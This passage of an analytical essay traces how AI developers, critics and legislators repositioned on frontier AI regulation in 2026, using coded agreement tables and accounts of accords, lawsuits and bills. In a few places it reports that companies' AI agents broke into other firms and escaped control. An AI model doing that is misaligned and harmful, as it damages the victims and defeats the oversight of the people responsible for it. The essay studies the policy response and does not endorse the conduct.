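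- Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked development, with a waiver from antitrust law so that they could do so legally.
- Governments would extend the coordination internationally, including to authoritarian states.

Amodei wasn't asking for a moratorium, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* stresses.

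His rivals endorsed different parts of this plan. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. A day later he added that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". According to Yeni Safak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed towards the right path but that the details still needed work. He linked it to his company's earlier call for an industry standards body. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but also wanted open-source models to thrive and warned against control by a "handful of entities".

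Critics of the industry remained unconvinced. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's account of a commercial race to the bottom but objected to letting the companies regulate themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf and Amodei would be linked in a network based on claims about the problem, but not in one based on claims about who should solve it. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture a year earlier, again quickly questioned Amodei's motives.

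On September 29, Altman, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed an accord on AI with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely concerned with internal and external auditors, though it did not rule out later regulation. Trump encouraged the industry to police itself and objected to anything that might hold it back. Companies that had just asked for binding rules had joined a president who preferred voluntary ones. They gave up little by signing, and refusing would have offended an administration that had already shown it could restrict their products.

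### Who moved?

The table below codes five actors' positions on four claims. Each cell shows the actor's position before July 21, then its position afterwards. A plus means support, and "none" means there is no dated statement to code.

| Actor | Binding national rules | Outside evaluators inside companies | A way to slow down together | States may regulate until Congress acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
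| Anthropic | + / + | none / + | + / + | + / + |
| OpenAI | none / + | none / + | none / + | + / + |
| Google DeepMind | none / none | none / none | none / + | none / none |
| xAI | none / none | none / none | none / + | none / none |
| Future of Life Institute | none / + | none / none | none / none | none / + |

The institute's entries come from the letter it signed to Senate leaders on September 16. The Trump administration is left out because signing a voluntary accord shows neither support for nor opposition to binding rules.

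The agreement scores follow the same formula as in the earlier four-actor example.

| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.5 | 1 |
| Anthropic and Future of Life Institute | 0 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI and Future of Life Institute | 0 | 0.67 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 0 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic and xAI | 0 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI and xAI | 0 | 0.4 |
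| Google DeepMind and xAI | No score | 1 |

All of these pairs moved closer, but every change in the first table is from silence to support, not a reversal of a recorded position. Google DeepMind and xAI get a perfect score because Hassabis and Musk each wrote approvingly about the same essay, which is weak evidence of an alliance.

The claim about state laws is the only one that Anthropic and OpenAI both addressed before and after the breach. They agreed on it both times, so their score on that claim is 1 in each period. Their overall score rose from 0.5 to 1 only because they took positions where they previously had none on record, OpenAI on the other three claims and Anthropic on outside evaluators. If OpenAI's support for "reverse federalism" counts as support for national rules, their score before the breach was already 0.8.

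Silence before July may hide opposition, and a company that starts asking for binding rules has done something new even if it never opposed them. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) is fair in using the stronger word, "U-turn", if the comparison starts in early 2025. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) observed that the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. OpenAI's change was one more step in the direction it was already going by June 2026, and it brought the company back to its position from the years when AI companies were begging for regulation.

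The wording of the claims matters just as much. The table shows no movement by Anthropic on slowing down because the claim it uses is about having a way to slow down, which the company already wanted in June. In September, Amodei went further, writing that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. A narrower claim, such as "developers should slow down now", would show Anthropic moving as well.

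The claim about state laws does not capture a disagreement between OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI supports state laws until Congress acts, but the institute wants states to remain free to go further even after a federal law passes. If the claim were "federal law should leave states free to go further", OpenAI would have no statement to code in either period, and the pair's score after the breach would fall from 0.67 to 0.4. Counting OpenAI's 2025 request for a federal override as opposition would lower the score to 0.

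In August, a month after the breach, OpenAI asked Massachusetts legislators to drop frequent outside reviews of models from a bill, a requirement that Anthropic supported. Adding those reviews as a fifth claim lowers the pair's score after the breach from 1 to (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. The breach had given both companies a reason to favour outside scrutiny, but they still disagreed about how much a state should require.

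### Why OpenAI moved when it did

OpenAI's position changed most, and Altman's statements are the best evidence that the breach mattered. He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to adapt, according to Axios. He said this voluntarily, even though it drew attention to his own company's failure.

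OpenAI officially gave a different reason. Lehane wrote that binding rules were needed because AI could accelerate AI development, and OpenAI attributed some of its new endorsements in California to the "recent jump in capabilities". *Pacing the Frontier* also bases its case on the automation of research, and Amodei listed self-improving AI before the breach among his concerns. Taken literally, these statements suggest that growing capabilities explain more than the breach does. But a company would rather tell the public that its product has become very powerful than that it lost control of it. The two explanations also overlap, because agents that can break into other companies are evidence of new capabilities.

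One way to separate them is to look at policies unrelated to escaping agents. If the breach alone had changed OpenAI's mind, its new positions should mostly concern testing, containment and incident reporting. But of the four California bills it backed on September 9, one covers companion chatbots used by children and another requires suppliers of synthetic genes to screen orders for dangerous sequences. This suggests a broader change of policy. The test isn't decisive, because OpenAI may have already endorsed those two bills. It said it had not previously endorsed "some" of the four, but didn't specify which in the passage that The Business Times quotes.

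The complaint about ad hoc federal control would lead OpenAI to want written rules even without an incident. But that complaint already existed in June, so it doesn't explain why the company waited until September, though the legislative calendar might. On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties could introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. OpenAI had long wanted a single national standard, so endorsing national rules the day before news of the bill broke would have been sensible lobbying even if its agents had behaved perfectly. But the senators may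 also have been reacting to the incidents, in which case the breach influenced OpenAI indirectly, through Congress.

The planned share offerings are a weaker explanation because they could push a company either way. A company about to sell shares may want to reassure investors that regulators won't close it down, or to avoid suggesting that growth will slow. Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus by September, when its chief executive called for slower development. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because doing so would be "ill-advised" while concern about safety was growing. International Business Times presents this as a delay, but also reports that OpenAI's finance chief had told employees the month before that a listing could come as early as 2027. OpenAI may therefore have given up nothing by ruling out 2026.

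For several others, the breach was an occasion to repeat an older position, which is enough to explain their stance. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023, Anthropic had asked for binding rules in June, and the Future of Life Institute has wanted them throughout. Google DeepMind's call for a standards body came before Amodei's essay, but it is unclear whether it came before the breach.

The breach probably affected the timing and tone of OpenAI's move more than its direction. The company already supported binding state laws and found federal rules attractive, and its own account of the move emphasises capabilities. But the public embarrassment made it harder to keep defending voluntary commitments for another year. Fukushima played a similar role in Germany, where the conditions for a nuclear exit existed before the accident. One company's move isn't enough to confirm this interpretation.

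### What the actors did

The Indian Express reports that after the breach, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, for a little over two weeks. The pause is better evidence than a post on X that OpenAI took the problem seriously, because the company gave up time in a race it believed it was in. But OpenAI acted alone, and it then released the model to a limited group of users. The pause therefore isn't evidence of an alliance with anybody.

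The promises about evaluators are more than general statements but less than actions. Anthropic described what the evaluators would get in enough detail for outsiders to check later, and Altman copied the commitment within a day. The companies may have coordinated, but it is equally possible that OpenAI read Anthropic's announcement and did not want to look less careful. Lehane's claim that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks supports coordination, although neither of the other two companies confirmed it.

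A court may have to decide whether AI companies coordinated or were only aligned. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit, filed by September 21, which claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and so potentially harmed paying subscribers. (SpaceXAI is Musk's AI company, also known as xAI.) To show coordination, the plaintiffs need to prove an agreement, and public statements of support for slowing down are poor evidence of one. If the companies have to hand over internal messages, the case could produce better evidence about this alliance than any number of coded statements. The suit also gives the companies a reason to avoid meetings while it is pending, and it helps explain why Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, the kind of exemption that the FTC's chair compared to "moat digging".

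The companies' contracts and lawsuits make it harder to infer alliances from their public statements. Anthropic was already a major customer of Musk's for data-centre capacity when he endorsed Amodei's essay. He may have been sincere, but he had less reason to quarrel with a paying customer than with an ordinary rival. Musk and Altman supported the essay on the same day, but their legal conflict continued. In late November OpenAI was choosing a lawyer to defend it in an antitrust trial involving Musk, according to a PYMNTS headline.

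Changes in the law were smaller than the announcements suggest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of the four California bills on the day OpenAI endorsed them. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that one of them, SB 813, sets criteria for approving independent evaluators but does not require developers to hire one. The other, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, but audits covered by the law do not have to come from a registered auditor until 2029. Both bills had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them, so its support cannot have helped them pass. OpenAI's proposal for national rules did not name any federal bill, according to the same report, so the company can support binding rules in general and still oppose each bill that comes up.

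### What lasted until December

A White House task force, which had adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, met the accord's signatories on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31. They would also "aim to" have a committee of board members review their compliance by January 31, 2027. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, instead describe December 31 as a deadline that the White House set. CNA's account, in which the companies are the government's partners rather than its subjects, is probably closer to the truth, because there is no legal penalty for missing the date.

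Only the companies and the administration appear in the White House's account of that meeting. Field theorists would expect this of incumbents. The companies whose models had broken into other firms were setting dates for checking those models, while the groups that had warned about such failures were asking Congress for stronger measures.

In Congress the biggest change concerned state laws. The June draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have suspended state laws on developing models, and the Senate draft in September would have overridden them too. By December 4 there were three serious bills on frontier AI, and Hashim and colleagues report that none of them would override stronger state laws. All three would let the government block dangerous models:

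- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

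Trahan is the only actor here who clearly changed sides on a claim, since she had co-written the June draft. But her rewrite became public after the elections, in which Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined AI with data centres, many of those voters may have cared mainly about electricity bills. Even so, the election explains her change at least as well as the breach does, because she no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill through the House.

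The other authors had not necessarily changed their minds. Part of the apparent shift arose because different legislators wrote the June, September and December texts. Only the SAFE draft had a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. None of the three was law, and according to AP, lawmakers still had not agreed on whether federal rules should override the states. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists the binding duties that existed or were coming, which were from the states: California's disclosure law, New York's from January 2027 and Illinois's yearly audits from 2028.

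The Nvidia scandal became part of the AI safety dispute even though it had nothing to do with rogue agents. In late October, The New York Times reported that American officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned, then returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the company's board, as Lau and colleagues recount. Senator Elizabeth Warren used the affair to argue that technology billionaires could not police themselves. That was also the main objection to the accord, so a coder who found more lawmakers demanding binding AI rules in December could easily attribute the increase to the July breach when the scandal had caused it.

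New participants also entered the debate. House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reporting and for government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A new group, Irreplaceable, began spending at least $1 million on a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

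As the laboratories moved towards the critics' earlier demands, the critics demanded more. Amodei, Altman and Irreplaceable would all agree that AI development should slow down, but only Irreplaceable wants it to stop. Companies and campaigners may be at least as far apart as they were in June, even though both now use language that mostly campaigners used in 2023.

The SAFE draft would force the laboratories to be more specific about which evaluators they would accept. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised access to outside evaluators, but the draft would send in government evaluators. It relies on a centre in the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at what appears to be the same centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The administration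 had already put export controls on Anthropic's models, and Amodei's June proposal included protection against political favouritism. Anthropic could object to the government's evaluators without contradicting its support for evaluators it had invited.
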